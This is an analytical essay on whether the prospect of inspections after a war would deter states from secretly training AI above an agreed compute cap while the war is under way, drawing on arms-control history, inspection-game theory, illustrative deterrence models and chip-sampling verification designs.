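# Whether the prospect of postwar inspection deters covert AI development during a war

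## What postwar inspection means and what it must do to deter

Postwar inspection is the examination of a state's records, hardware and people after fighting ends, to establish what the state did during the war. Inspectors have searched Germany, Iraq and other countries for forbidden weapons in this way. For artificial intelligence (AI), the practice is still a proposal. Much of its value would depend on whether a government that expects inspection would keep to a limit on AI during the war, while nobody is monitoring it.

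Suppose two rival states have agreed not to train any AI system with more than a fixed amount of computation. Their large data centres log what the chips are doing, and inspectors from a joint body visit to check the logs against the machines. The states have also agreed that if war breaks out, the logging will continue, the logs will stay sealed until the fighting ends, and the inspectors will then return to open them. War breaks out and the inspectors leave. A year later, one side is losing. Its scientists tell the head of government that a training run far above the cap might produce a system that could turn the war around, and that the enemy would not detect the run while it was happening. The inspectors might return in two years, in five, or not at all.

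The peacetime half of this case resembles an arrangement that *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) outlines for the United States and China. The two governments would declare any large training run in advance. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint technical secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and request access where something looked wrong. Each state would get warning of the other's large runs, and both could continue developing AI as long as they declared them. A cap would require more than this, especially if it had to hold in wartime.

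The cap in the example limits training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Daley defends monitoring training compute in the near term because a very large run needs chips, power and coordination on an industrial scale and leaves evidence before the model is finished. But training compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, and reasoning models can gain abilities from extra computation when they are used, without a new training run. Inspectors could therefore find that a state had stayed within its cap and still had the capabilities the cap was meant to prevent.

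Covert AI development means secret training or research that breaks an agreed limit of this kind. States might want such a limit to prevent two separate outcomes. One side could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to win the war and dictate the peace. Humans could also lose control to a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and may resist correction. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) names both as possible consequences of superintelligence but says their likelihood is unknown.

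These dangers push a wartime leader in opposite directions. The hope of a decisive advantage tempts the leader to cheat. A misaligned system would threaten the cheater along with everyone else, so a leader who takes that danger seriously has a reason to hold back whether or not inspectors return. The prospect of inspection is therefore most needed to deter a leader who believes in the advantage and dismisses the risk.

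### Deterring, reassuring and catching in time

Verification means checking whether a party keeps to an agreement. It can deter a violation by making a government expect punishment, reassure the other side that no violation is taking place, or detect a violation early enough for someone to stop the harm. Nuclear inspection is the obvious model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says its safeguards do all three. These safeguards are the reports, measurements and visits it uses to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

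In a booklet from the early 1980s, the IAEA said the main value of safeguards was evidence that a state is honouring its commitments. It called deterrence a "subsidiary purpose", which works through the risk of early detection and "the ignominy and sanctions that might follow". Elsewhere it says that deterrence matters in very few real cases, if any. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA expects deterrence to increase with its detection capabilities, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". Despite decades of inspecting states, the agency therefore offers no measure of how far inspection deters them. That is reasonable for a peacetime system in which, in the agency's own view, hardly any member needs deterring, but a government that is losing a war is harder to deter.

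The absence of known violations is also weak evidence of compliance. The same booklet reported that, twelve years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force, nobody had established or seriously alleged a breach of it. But according to the IAEA glossary, the agency had to strengthen its methods in the 1990s because undeclared nuclear material and activities had been found in some of the states under its fullest form of safeguards.

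Postwar inspection serves these functions at different times. After the war it can reassure, by showing each side whether the other now has a dangerous system, which both would want to know before settling a peace. During the war it can only deter, because the logs are sealed and each government has to guess what the other is doing. Fear alone can lead a government to start a programme. According to the IAEA booklet, the American project that built the first atomic bombs began out of fear that Nazi Germany was developing one. A state that suspects its enemy of secret training may start its own for the same reason.

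### Timely detection, and why a later check gives it up

Nuclear safeguards have a formal standard for speed of detection. The model agreement for NPT members, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, sets the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence "by the risk of early detection". The IAEA later quantified both "timely" and "significant quantities", setting the latter at 8 kilograms for plutonium. The natural measure of "timely" is the time a state would need to turn the missing material into a bomb, because an alarm raised within that time gives other governments a chance to act before the weapon exists.

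For AI, the corresponding quantities are the size of the undeclared run that inspectors must be able to detect and how quickly they must detect it. Daley leaves both as open questions and expects politicians as much as engineers to settle them, because governments must decide how much doubt to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same decision early in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the treaty needed inspectors on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both figures reflected how much doubt each government would accept rather than a seismological calculation. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

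This was the debate over "adequate" verification, which technical facts narrowed but did not settle. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban emphasized that possibility, as Daley recounts from Nancy Gallagher's history of the subject, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what a cheating state would risk. *The politics of verification*, a chapter published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in the 1980s, likewise treats adequacy as an essentially political notion that groups with different interests will interpret differently. It also reports that negotiators sometimes demanded strict inspection because they expected the other side to refuse it, which is a reason for caution about the whole argument.

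In 1963, both sides were negotiating over annual inspections that would take place while the treaty was in force, whereas in the wartime case there are no inspections until the war ends.

Timely detection here means discovering a violation early enough to deny the violator its benefit or prevent the harm. Retrospective verification means checking compliance after the period in question, using evidence that has survived. It deliberately gives up timeliness for secrecy. The SIPRI chapter illustrates this trade-off with the "Open Skies" plan of 1955, under which American and Soviet aircraft would have photographed each other's territory. The flights might have eased fears of surprise attack, but they would also have given the American air force the accurate target data it lacked, and Moscow refused. Records of AI computing have the same double use. According to Daley, a monitor could learn from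 them how fast a state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks lie and which sites serve national security. No belligerent would give its enemy that information during the war, so keeping such records is conceivable only if they stay sealed until peace. Harack describes cryptographic methods by which a state could later prove what it had computed without exposing the data.

Daley writes that a regime which discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", so he wants checks during training. Postwar inspectors would come later still, too late to halt the run or alert the other side in time to answer it. The prospect of inspection could therefore deter a run only through the consequences of exposure. The strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in 1961 when he asked what happens after detection.

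### The chain of conditions

For those consequences to weigh on the leader in the example, five things have to hold, each depending on the ones before.

1. Evidence survives the war. Bombing can destroy a data centre and its logs, and a government that has cheated has every reason to finish the job. A run on chips that were never in the inventory may leave no log in the first place, only hardware, power records and the memories of the people who worked on it.

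2. Inspectors gain access. A promise made before the war has to bind whoever holds the territory after it, including a government that has just won and sees no need to open its doors.

3. They find the violation and can show that it was one. Daley points out that a state might spread a run across several firms or countries, which leaves inspectors to add up the pieces and decide whose they are. The legal position needs care too. The NPT lets a party withdraw on three months' notice when "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the IAEA booklet gives the threat of nuclear attack as an example. If an AI cap had a similar clause, a state at war might simply leave, and the inspectors would return to find no breach. The agreement would have to state that the cap continues through a war.

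4. A penalty follows. What counts is the marginal penalty, the cost that a violator bears for the violation itself, beyond what the war's outcome already costs it. Daley suggests tighter inspection or the loss of market access as responses to a breach. Those are peacetime instruments, and they bite less on a country that is already in ruins or under occupation.

5. The leader deciding today expects all of this, and cares. A penalty that falls on a successor, or on the country after the leader is dead or in exile, may count for little in a meeting about next month's offensive.

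A penalty requires all of the first four conditions to hold, so it can be unlikely even when each condition is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones do. The chance of a penalty is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. At 90 per cent each it is about 66 per cent, and at 50 per cent about 6 per cent. The fifth condition is separate because it concerns what the leader believes these chances to be and how much weight the leader gives to a distant penalty. A 41 per cent chance of a severe penalty may be enough to stop a government from cheating for a small gain, but it is a much weaker deterrent when cheating might win the war.

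Preparation can strengthen some parts of this deterrent more than others. States can agree in peacetime on how to keep records and what counts as a breach. They have far less control over who will be in charge when the war ends, and the main objections to relying on postwar inspection start with that problem. A state that cheats and wins may never be inspected. Even if inspectors do get in, a violator exposed late may face little punishment. And a misaligned system may already exist when inspectors arrive, in which case no penalty would undo the harm.

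### Where diplomacy stands

The agreement in the example is some way off. A search of US–China news up to late November 2026 found no binding limit on AI development between the two countries; the search did not cover other pairs of powers. Washington and Beijing do have a dialogue, which Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, citing a White House fact sheet issued on 25 September after President Trump's summit with President Xi. The two sides would discuss the risks and benefits of what the administration now calls "super intelligence", with the next meeting due by November, and would open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other.

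US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which carried the account from the state news agency Xinhua.

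Trump went further on his return, telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on the technology. In September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. The same day, Bessent was more definite about one understanding, saying both presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said that American laboratories must keep their technological lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

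The understanding on human involvement concerns how armed forces use AI. It does not limit what either country may train, so a government could comply fully while building a system of any size. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. For the wartime case to arise, the two countries would first have to agree on a cap, then on inspectors, and then on records that both would continue to keep after the inspectors left.

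The evidence on whether such records would restrain anyone is indirect. A search found no study of this exact question. The closest evidence comes from deterrence theory, inspections after earlier wars, statistical studies of delayed punishment, and measurements of how fast AI is advancing. None of it covers a government deciding in wartime whether to break a limit on AI, so any answer depends on extrapolating from other settings.

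## Theory: when a later inspection changes a wartime decision

A leader considering breaking the cap has to judge whether inspectors would find out and what would happen if they did. Around 1960, American discussion of arms control focused mostly on detection. Iklé (1960) examined the consequences in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum. He argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh what it gains by cheating. He considered four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoring it.

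Iklé made the argument again in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his warning that a violator may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". War makes each of these easier. A state that wins can discourage a reaction, and one that burns its records can circumvent it. A state already in ruins may absorb it with little further harm.

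### Restoring the balance and punishing the cheater

Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. Restorative measures return the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement. If a country breaks a ban on nuclear tests, for example, its rival starts testing too. Iklé expected this to deter little, because the cheater gains an advantage if nobody notices and is no worse off than it would have been without the agreement if somebody does.

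Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied. In Iklé's account, the injured country changes its view of its rival, stops relying on negotiated restraint and spends heavily on arms, so the violator risks a long-term reversal of its military fortunes for a short-term gain. Iklé wrote that governments that want to deter violations must show they are ready to make a "double sacrifice" themselves, by carrying a heavier defence burden and risking a sharper arms race.

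After a war, restoring the balance is harder than it was in Iklé's test-ban case. Inspectors can delete a forbidden model and confiscate the chips that trained it, but they cannot reverse the outcome of a battle that the model helped to win. If the other side responded in kind, it would carry out a second training run above the cap, which would add to the danger of a misaligned system. Roberts describes a similar difficulty with biological weapons. The United States gave up its own arsenal in 1969 and was not going to rebuild it in response to Russia's breaking the ban.

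Punishing a violation after a war is difficult because the states that would have to make the double sacrifice have just finished fighting. Iklé thought that even in peacetime an injured country might not want to endanger "long-term policies which seem more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion". A training run that inspectors discover two years after the armistice is an accomplished evasion, and by then the injured country may care more about trade, reconstruction or keeping the peace. Iklé also had little faith in world opinion, writing that "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short". He doubted that economic and political sanctions would last without military measures behind them. He also expected sanctions to work less well on adventurous violators than on cautious ones, and a leader who would stake a war on a secret AI system is presumably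 adventurous.

Roberts returned to Iklé's question forty years later. In that time, the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, treaties had acquired standing bodies to investigate complaints, and the United Nations Security Council had become the last resort for enforcement. Sanctions had sometimes helped, as in the 1990s, when the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited them with helping to move North Korea towards a deal. But Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of regime. He concluded that the problem had hardly changed, even though the context had changed fundamentally.

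He also noticed that states seldom help punish a violation that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. The number of states willing to punish a breach of an AI cap might therefore depend on which danger they believe it posed. Outsiders would have a reason to help if they feared a misaligned system, which would threaten them too. But if they saw the breach as a failed attempt at decisive advantage, which threatened only the enemy, many may regard it after the war as somebody else's grievance.

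### A model of the leader's choice

A small model helps to show how large the penalty has to be. It is illustrative, and its numbers come from no actual war.

Suppose a state that complies with the cap wins the war with probability *w*, and covert AI development adds *a* to that probability. Winning is worth *V* more to the leader than not winning. If the state cheats and does not win, inspectors get in with probability *q* and then find and prove the violation with probability *d*. The state then suffers a marginal penalty *F*, but the leader counts only a fraction *k* of it, because it comes late and may fall on somebody else. In this version, a state that cheats and wins never faces inspectors.

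Complying is then worth *wV*. Cheating is worth (*w* + *a*)*V* − (1 − *w* − *a*)*qdkF*. Cheating therefore pays when

*aV* > (1 − *w* − *a*)*qdkF*

The left side is what cheating adds to the expected value of the war. The right side is the penalty as the leader sees it, multiplied by the chance of facing it.

The table assumes an evenly balanced war (*w* = 0.5) and sets *V* at 100, so penalties can be read as percentages of the value of victory. It uses *q* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.9, which are generous to the inspectors, and *k* = 1, which means the leader weighs a distant penalty as heavily as an immediate one. It gives the smallest penalty that would deter, both under these assumptions and if inspectors always got in and always found the violation.

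| Added chance of victory (*a*) | Cheater's chance of not winning | Penalty needed | Penalty needed with perfect inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 18 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 106 | 67 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 238 | 150 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 635 | 400 |

When *a* rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the gain from cheating becomes four times as large, but the penalty needed to deter it becomes sixteen times as large, because *a* affects both sides of the inequality. A more useful system raises the expected gain and makes the cheater more likely to win and so escape inspection. The deterrent is therefore weakest where cheating is most valuable. At *a* = 0.5, cheating would make victory certain, so no penalty would deter it. Better inspection does not solve this problem, as the last column shows.

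A penalty of 40 is conceivable. The leader would regard it as two-fifths as bad as forgoing victory, and years of exclusion from trade in advanced chips might be that bad. A penalty of 635 would have to be more than six times as bad as forgoing victory. A leader might see death or the fall of the regime that way, but defeat may bring those anyway. Much of the case for or against postwar inspection depends on the real size of *a*, which is a question for military evidence.

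Leaders probably give less weight to a distant penalty than to an immediate one. If *k* is 0.5, every figure in the two penalty columns doubles, and at 0.25 it quadruples. Statistical studies have tried to measure how much delay weakens punishment in practice.

A change of leader has a more mixed effect than *k* alone suggests. It can help postwar inspectors, since a new government may open archives that the old one would have kept shut. Roberts gives Russia as his example of a change of regime restoring compliance. Domestic upheaval may also make agreements easier to reach, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). But these effects add little to deterrence if the leader making the wartime decision expects to be out of power by the time of the inspection.

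The model assumes that a victorious cheater is never punished, and this simplification matters. Suppose instead that a victorious cheater has a one in ten chance of facing inspectors, who prove the violation as reliably as before. At *a* = 0.4 the penalty needed falls from 635 to about 278, because a cheater with that advantage wins, and so faces this added risk, nine times in ten. A winning leader is also more likely to still be in office to suffer the penalty. When the advantage is large, then, a way to inspect and penalize winners would deter more than better access to losers. It would have to come from states outside the war that have something the winner wants. The Security Council could not provide it against the United States or China, because both hold vetoes.

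The model also leaves out wrongful convictions. If inspectors wrongly convict one in ten of the compliant states they examine, the penalty needed rises only from 40 to 46 at *a* = 0.1, but from 635 to about 1,430 at *a* = 0.4. A compliant state in this war fails to win half the time and then risks wrongful conviction, whereas the cheater usually wins and so avoids inspection. Credible evidence is also hard to obtain. Iklé wanted findings that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial. Roberts recalls that American allies came to doubt Washington's evidence after the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration accused Moscow and its allies of chemical and biological attacks in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia but could not substantiate the charge.

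### Victory, settlement and defeat

A leader who fails to win may negotiate a peace and stay in power, or may lose everything. The model so far does not distinguish between these outcomes, but a penalty for breaking an AI cap would affect the leader quite differently in each.

After a negotiated settlement, the government still wants sanctions lifted, prisoners returned and trade restored, and the other side can make these depend on inspection. If inspectors find a forbidden run, the terms get worse. After a total defeat, the victors may occupy the country, remove the government and put its leaders on trial because of the war itself. The marginal penalty is only what the violation adds to these consequences, which may be very little.

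If half the endings short of victory are total defeats, in which covert development adds no further penalty, the chance of being penalized for it halves and the penalty needed to deter it doubles. At *a* = 0.1 the penalty needed rises from about 40 to about 79, and at *a* = 0.4 from about 635 to about 1,270. Deterrence then depends entirely on the prospect of a settlement, so it works mainly on leaders who expect the war to end in one.

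Unfortunately, settlements are also where inspectors may have the most trouble getting in. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) compared four cases of states that broke arms control obligations and concluded that compliance is particularly hard to secure from a state that had to accept a postwar agreement but came through the war intact. Germany after 1918 was such a state, because it had not been invaded and much of its military leadership was still in place. West Germany after 1945, by contrast, accepted disarmament and occupation readily. So a thoroughly defeated country may let inspectors in when there is little left to threaten it with, while an intact one has plenty to lose but is also able to obstruct them. If *q* in the settlements is 0.4 instead of 0.7, the penalty needed at *a* = 0.1 rises again, from 79 to about 139.

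Koch and her co-authors report that deterrence failed in all four cases, but they concede that the sample is skewed because they picked cases of noncompliance. They found that fear of detection had some deterrent effect in Germany in the 1920s and in Iraq, though it was far from complete. They judge that the most important factors were how much each side had at stake and how long its resolve lasted. In three of the four cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. This evidence may be too pessimistic for a war that ends in stalemate. In the German and Iraqi cases, winners imposed terms on losers, whereas after a stalemate each side would want to see the other's records. Either could refuse access until it received the same, so both would have a reason to let inspectors in, one that the Weimar Republic never had.

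Total defeat may also not ruin everyone involved. A data-centre manager or chief scientist might expect to keep working under an occupation, so prosecution for taking part in a forbidden run would leave them worse off than defeat alone. The threat of prosecution could therefore deter staff even where it fails to deter the leader, but they would weigh it against whatever the government does to people who refuse orders in wartime.

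### Leaders who are already losing

Taken literally, the model implies that a losing leader is easier to deter than a winning one, because a state that will probably lose even if it cheats will probably be inspected. The penalty needed is about 20 when *w* and *a* are both 0.1, and about 159 when *w* is 0.8 and *a* is unchanged.

The result for the losing side depends on a leader who still cares about penalties after losing, and there is a well-known reason to doubt that. Citizens cannot easily tell whether a leader's wartime decisions were sensible, so they judge by the outcome and remove leaders who lose. A leader who already expects to be removed has little more to fear from a worse defeat, but could stay in office by winning, even if victory is unlikely. Such a leader may keep fighting, or escalate, when the country would do better to stop. The political scientists George Downs and David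 Rocke called this "gambling for resurrection".

A covert training run would suit this kind of gamble well. It may come to nothing, but it could rescue the leader, and any penalty would come after a fall from power that the leader already expects. In the model this means a very low *k*. At *k* = 0.1, the penalty needed to deter the losing side rises from 20 to about 198, higher than for the side that is comfortably ahead. Most of the harm from losing now falls on the country, and a penalty on the country does not deter a leader who no longer expects to govern it.

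A losing leader might also cheat in the hope of a draw. Suppose a secret system has no chance of winning the war but some chance of turning a total defeat into a settlement, which is worth 60 to the leader compared with defeat. Inspections and penalties matter after a settlement, so cheating is worthwhile only if 60 is more than *qdkF*. With the original values of *q*, *d* and *k*, a penalty of about 95 would remove the temptation. The chance that the gamble succeeds doesn't affect this threshold, because the penalty applies only if there is a settlement. Postwar inspection is more promising in this case than against an attempt at outright victory. But a leader who expects execution or exile if defeated might value a settlement at far more than 60, and the penalty would have to rise in proportion.

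### What inspection theory assumes about the inspector

Mathematical work on inspection has mostly dealt with inspectors who could turn up at any time. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model of an inspector checking whether somebody keeps a legal obligation that they may have an interest in breaking. Ideally, the inspector finds a scheme that makes legal behaviour the better choice. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) gives the inspector a fixed number of checks to spread over events such as seismic signals under a test ban.

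*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalised Dresher's game to allow several violations with different rewards. In the smallest version, there are two periods and one inspection, and the inspected side loses as much from a detected violation as it would gain from a successful one. The inspected side would wait and cheat in the second period if the inspector always came in the first, and would cheat at once if the inspector always waited. So the inspector comes in the first period with probability one third, and the inspected side cheats in that period with the same probability. On average, the inspected side gains a third of the reward for a successful violation.

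The inspector can do better by committing to such a schedule in advance and announcing it. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, call this leadership. Von Stengel shows that the other side then behaves legally as long as any inspections remain. After the last inspection, it can cheat in every remaining period.

A war is a long series of periods in which everyone knows that no inspector will come. On von Stengel's assumptions, inspection could not deter violations during those periods, because his inspector can catch a violation only by being present when it happens. With sealed records, one visit after the war can cover every month of it. The scheme therefore depends on *d*, and thus on whether the records show what the machines did.

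In von Stengel's game, the violator keeps the reward from an earlier success even if the inspector catches a later violation, and records do not change this. In wartime the reward could be victory, and victory could cancel the inspection. A wartime cheater may therefore be able to prevent the only inspection, whereas von Stengel's inspector starts with a fixed number of visits that no violation can take away. This makes the published games more favourable to inspection than the case here.

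The result about leadership implies that terms of access and penalties will deter better if states settle them before a war than if they improvise them afterwards. But announcing these terms deters only if whoever announces them can carry them out, and neither belligerent can promise to inspect an enemy that has beaten it. States outside the war would have to make the commitment and keep it after one side has won.

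Some inspection models also include a deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a "critical time", the longest inspectors can take to detect illegal activity if the agreement is to meet its aims. A postwar inspection would miss any deadline that fell during the war, but it could still meet the paper's test of deterrence, which is that the expected gain from cheating is smaller than the gain from behaving legally.

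### A punishment that war has already used up

Theories of arms control between states explain where the punishment comes from, which inspection games leave out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model a state that may arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. In each period, secret arming succeeds with probability λ. The rival notices the attempt with probability τ and learns of a success at once. If the rival discovers either, the deal collapses and both sides lose the surplus *S* they gained by avoiding an arms race or a war.

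Leaving aside the cost of arming and the discounting of future gains, the deal can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G*

where *G* is what the new weapons would gain the cheater, compared with being caught and punished. Suppose arming has a one in ten chance of succeeding in each period and monitoring catches half of all attempts. The surplus then has to be worth at least 18 per cent of the gain. If arming succeeds half the time, it has to be worth 67 per cent. With no monitoring it must be as large as the gain itself, however slowly the arming goes.

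As in the table above, cheating takes more to prevent when it is faster and more consequential. Coe and Vaynman also argue that if monitoring revealed no military secrets, a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat. The rival would see the arming as soon as it began and respond as it would have without a deal, so cheating would gain nothing and both sides would lose the deal's savings. By this reasoning, a powerful AI system need not make a cap impossible in peacetime. The danger comes when the inspectors leave, because monitoring stops while the temptation to cheat stays high.

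War also removes the threat of punishment. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state complies because it wants to avoid war or an arms race, and the game ends when either begins. A government at war is already suffering that punishment. The only benefit others can still withhold is the value of the coming peace, and how much of it they can withhold depends, again, on whether the war ends in a settlement.

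They argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring good enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack, which is the trade-off that the Open Skies plan ran into. Sealing the logs eases this problem but does not remove it. By their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because it thought the United States would use them to bring down the regime, and it went on obstructing after it had suspended its weapons programmes. A state that had kept to an AI cap might also shut inspectors out after a war because it feared a still-hostile enemy. Refusal would then be poor evidence of guilt, and a penalty for refusing would punish some innocent states.

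Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, reach a related result about preventive war, a war that a state starts to stop a rival from growing stronger. If everybody can see a state make a military investment that would shift the balance of power, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing and peace holds. If the investment may go unnoticed, the state is tempted to present the shift as a fait accompli. Threatening a preventive war is pointless once the two sides are fighting. A government can still threaten to escalate or to bomb the data centres, but only in response to a training run it knows about or suspects.

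### Cheating out of fear

Debs and Monteiro also show that a state that cannot see what its rival is doing may strike without conclusive evidence. In a war between two states with sealed logs, such a strike could destroy the records inspectors would need later. A suspicious state could instead start its own secret programme.

The model can include this motive. Suppose a rival's secret system would expose the state to a crushing defeat, which the leader counts as a loss of 100 beyond failing to win. Having its own system would lower the chance of that defeat by 30 percentage points. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of the probability that the rival is cheating. Cheating then brings an extra expected benefit of 30*p*. At *a* = 0.1, with the other numbers unchanged, the penalty needed to deter cheating is 40 when *p* is 0, 63 when *p* is 0.2, and 99 when *p* is 0.5.

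Each side's *p* depends on what it thinks the other believes. Suppose both face the same figures and a penalty of 70. If each puts the chance that the other is cheating below about one in four, both are better off complying. If each puts it higher, both cheat. In both cases the expectation proves correct, even though the inspectors, the records and the penalty are the same. A later inspection reduces the fear that the rival is cheating only if both governments believe that it deters, and each believes that the other believes it. A penalty of 159 or more would deter even a leader who was certain that the rival was cheating. At *a* = 0.4, though, a penalty of that size would be far too small to deter even a leader who was certain that the rival was complying.

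Punishing a state less if it cheated only because its enemy had done so would weaken deterrence if leaders knew about the rule in advance, because nearly every leader in a war would expect to qualify. The rule may still seem fair, and inspectors might be able to establish who cheated first if the logs had reliable dates. Without it, a government would be expected to stay within the cap even while believing that its enemy is building the system that will defeat it.

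Much therefore depends on how suspicious the two governments are when the inspectors leave. After that, intelligence reports are more likely to raise suspicion than lower it, because finding an unexplained data centre is alarming, while finding none is only weak evidence that none exists.

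## Verification designs: what inspectors could establish about AI training after a war

In the model of the leader's choice, inspectors who got in found and proved a violation nine times in ten. Nobody has tested such a figure for AI training. There are only a few designs for checking large training runs, all published since 2023. They assume that inspectors come every few weeks or months, that chip owners co-operate and that the data centres are still standing. Even so, they allow a rough estimate of what a much later inspection could find and what could make it fail.

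### Snapshots of a model in training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design in detail. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has too many to fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of them. In Shavit's design, built-in software would interrupt each chip's work at random moments, once every ten days on average in his example, and copy that chip's piece of the weights to the owner's storage. The software would also record a hash, a short fingerprint that matches only that exact set of numbers.

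When inspectors later examine the chip, they read the fingerprint and ask the owner for the data behind it. They also ask for a transcript of the training run, which contains the training data in order, the settings and some intermediate versions of the model. They check that the transcript is genuine by rerunning short stretches of the training on a separate cluster that both sides trust. The owner's data stays inside that cluster, so the inspectors learn whether the run broke the rules without seeing the data. Shavit acknowledged that this step still needed much research. Existing methods were rules of thumb, and other researchers had already fooled some of them.

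Inspectors also have to know which chips exist. Shavit proposed a register that follows each chip from factory to owner. He thought this was feasible because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. But hundreds of thousands of older chips had already been sold, many without the security features his design needs. Some newer chips would also have to be exempt because scientists use the same hardware for climate models and other work. Inspectors could therefore check training only on the chips that a state submits to monitoring. In wartime, a government would probably be least willing to submit its military computers, which its enemy would most want checked.

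### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Suppose that a share *x* of all chips took part in a forbidden run, and that each of these had a chance *y* of saving at least one snapshot of it. A chip picked at random is then incriminating with probability *xy*. If inspectors check *s* chips, the chance that they miss the run altogether is (1 − *xy*)^*s*. To catch it with probability *c* they need

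*s* ≥ log(1 − *c*) / log(1 − *xy*)

This is Shavit's formula for the case where the time between inspectors' samples equals the length of the training run. His general version adds a factor for runs that last through several rounds of sampling.

Shavit's example assumes a world with ten million AI chips, more than five times the 2022 stock, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. A thirty-day training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 1,270 of them, or one in 7,900. About 95 per cent of the chips used in the run would hold a snapshot. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within thirty days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips every thirty days, or 232,000 a year. Shavit assumed that one inspector could check a thousand chips a year, so this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

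The estimate treats the whole world's chips as one pool because several firms or governments might combine theirs. A snapshot from before a training run passed the size cap doesn't prove a violation, since the owner could have stopped there. The method can therefore be relied on to catch only runs about twice the permitted size or larger. Smaller runs also take more inspectors to catch, about ten times as many for a run a tenth as large.

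### A single inspection, years after the run

Shavit's inspectors look for runs from the past few months. Postwar inspectors would be looking for a run from any time in the past several years, probably during one long visit. If the logs have survived, the delay matters little. Suppose 2 per cent of a country's chips took part in a forbidden run and all of them still hold evidence of it. A random sample of 150 chips would include at least one of them with about 95 per cent probability (1 − 0.98^150), whether the country has 100,000 chips or a million. If only 0.2 per cent took part, the inspectors would need to check about 1,500 chips. At 0.02 per cent they would need to check about 15,000, which would take fifteen people a year at Shavit's rate.

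Delay helps inspectors in one respect. Shavit points out that an owner has to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests inspectors will apply, and that inspectors can keep those tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods. A government that falsified a transcript early in a long war would have to hope the transcript could pass tests that researchers had not yet invented.

When a war destroys evidence, which chips are lost matters much more than how many. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, 2,000 of which took part in the training run. If bombing destroys half of all the chips at random, about 1,000 of the surviving 50,000 will have taken part. The share is still 2 per cent, so a random sample of 150 is as likely to include one as before. If the war instead destroys only 1,800 chips, all of them among the 2,000, the share falls to 0.2 per cent and the chance of finding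 one in a sample of 150 falls to 26 per cent. If the last 200 are destroyed too, the chance is zero because no remaining chip holds any trace of the run, even though the country has lost only 2 per cent of its chips.

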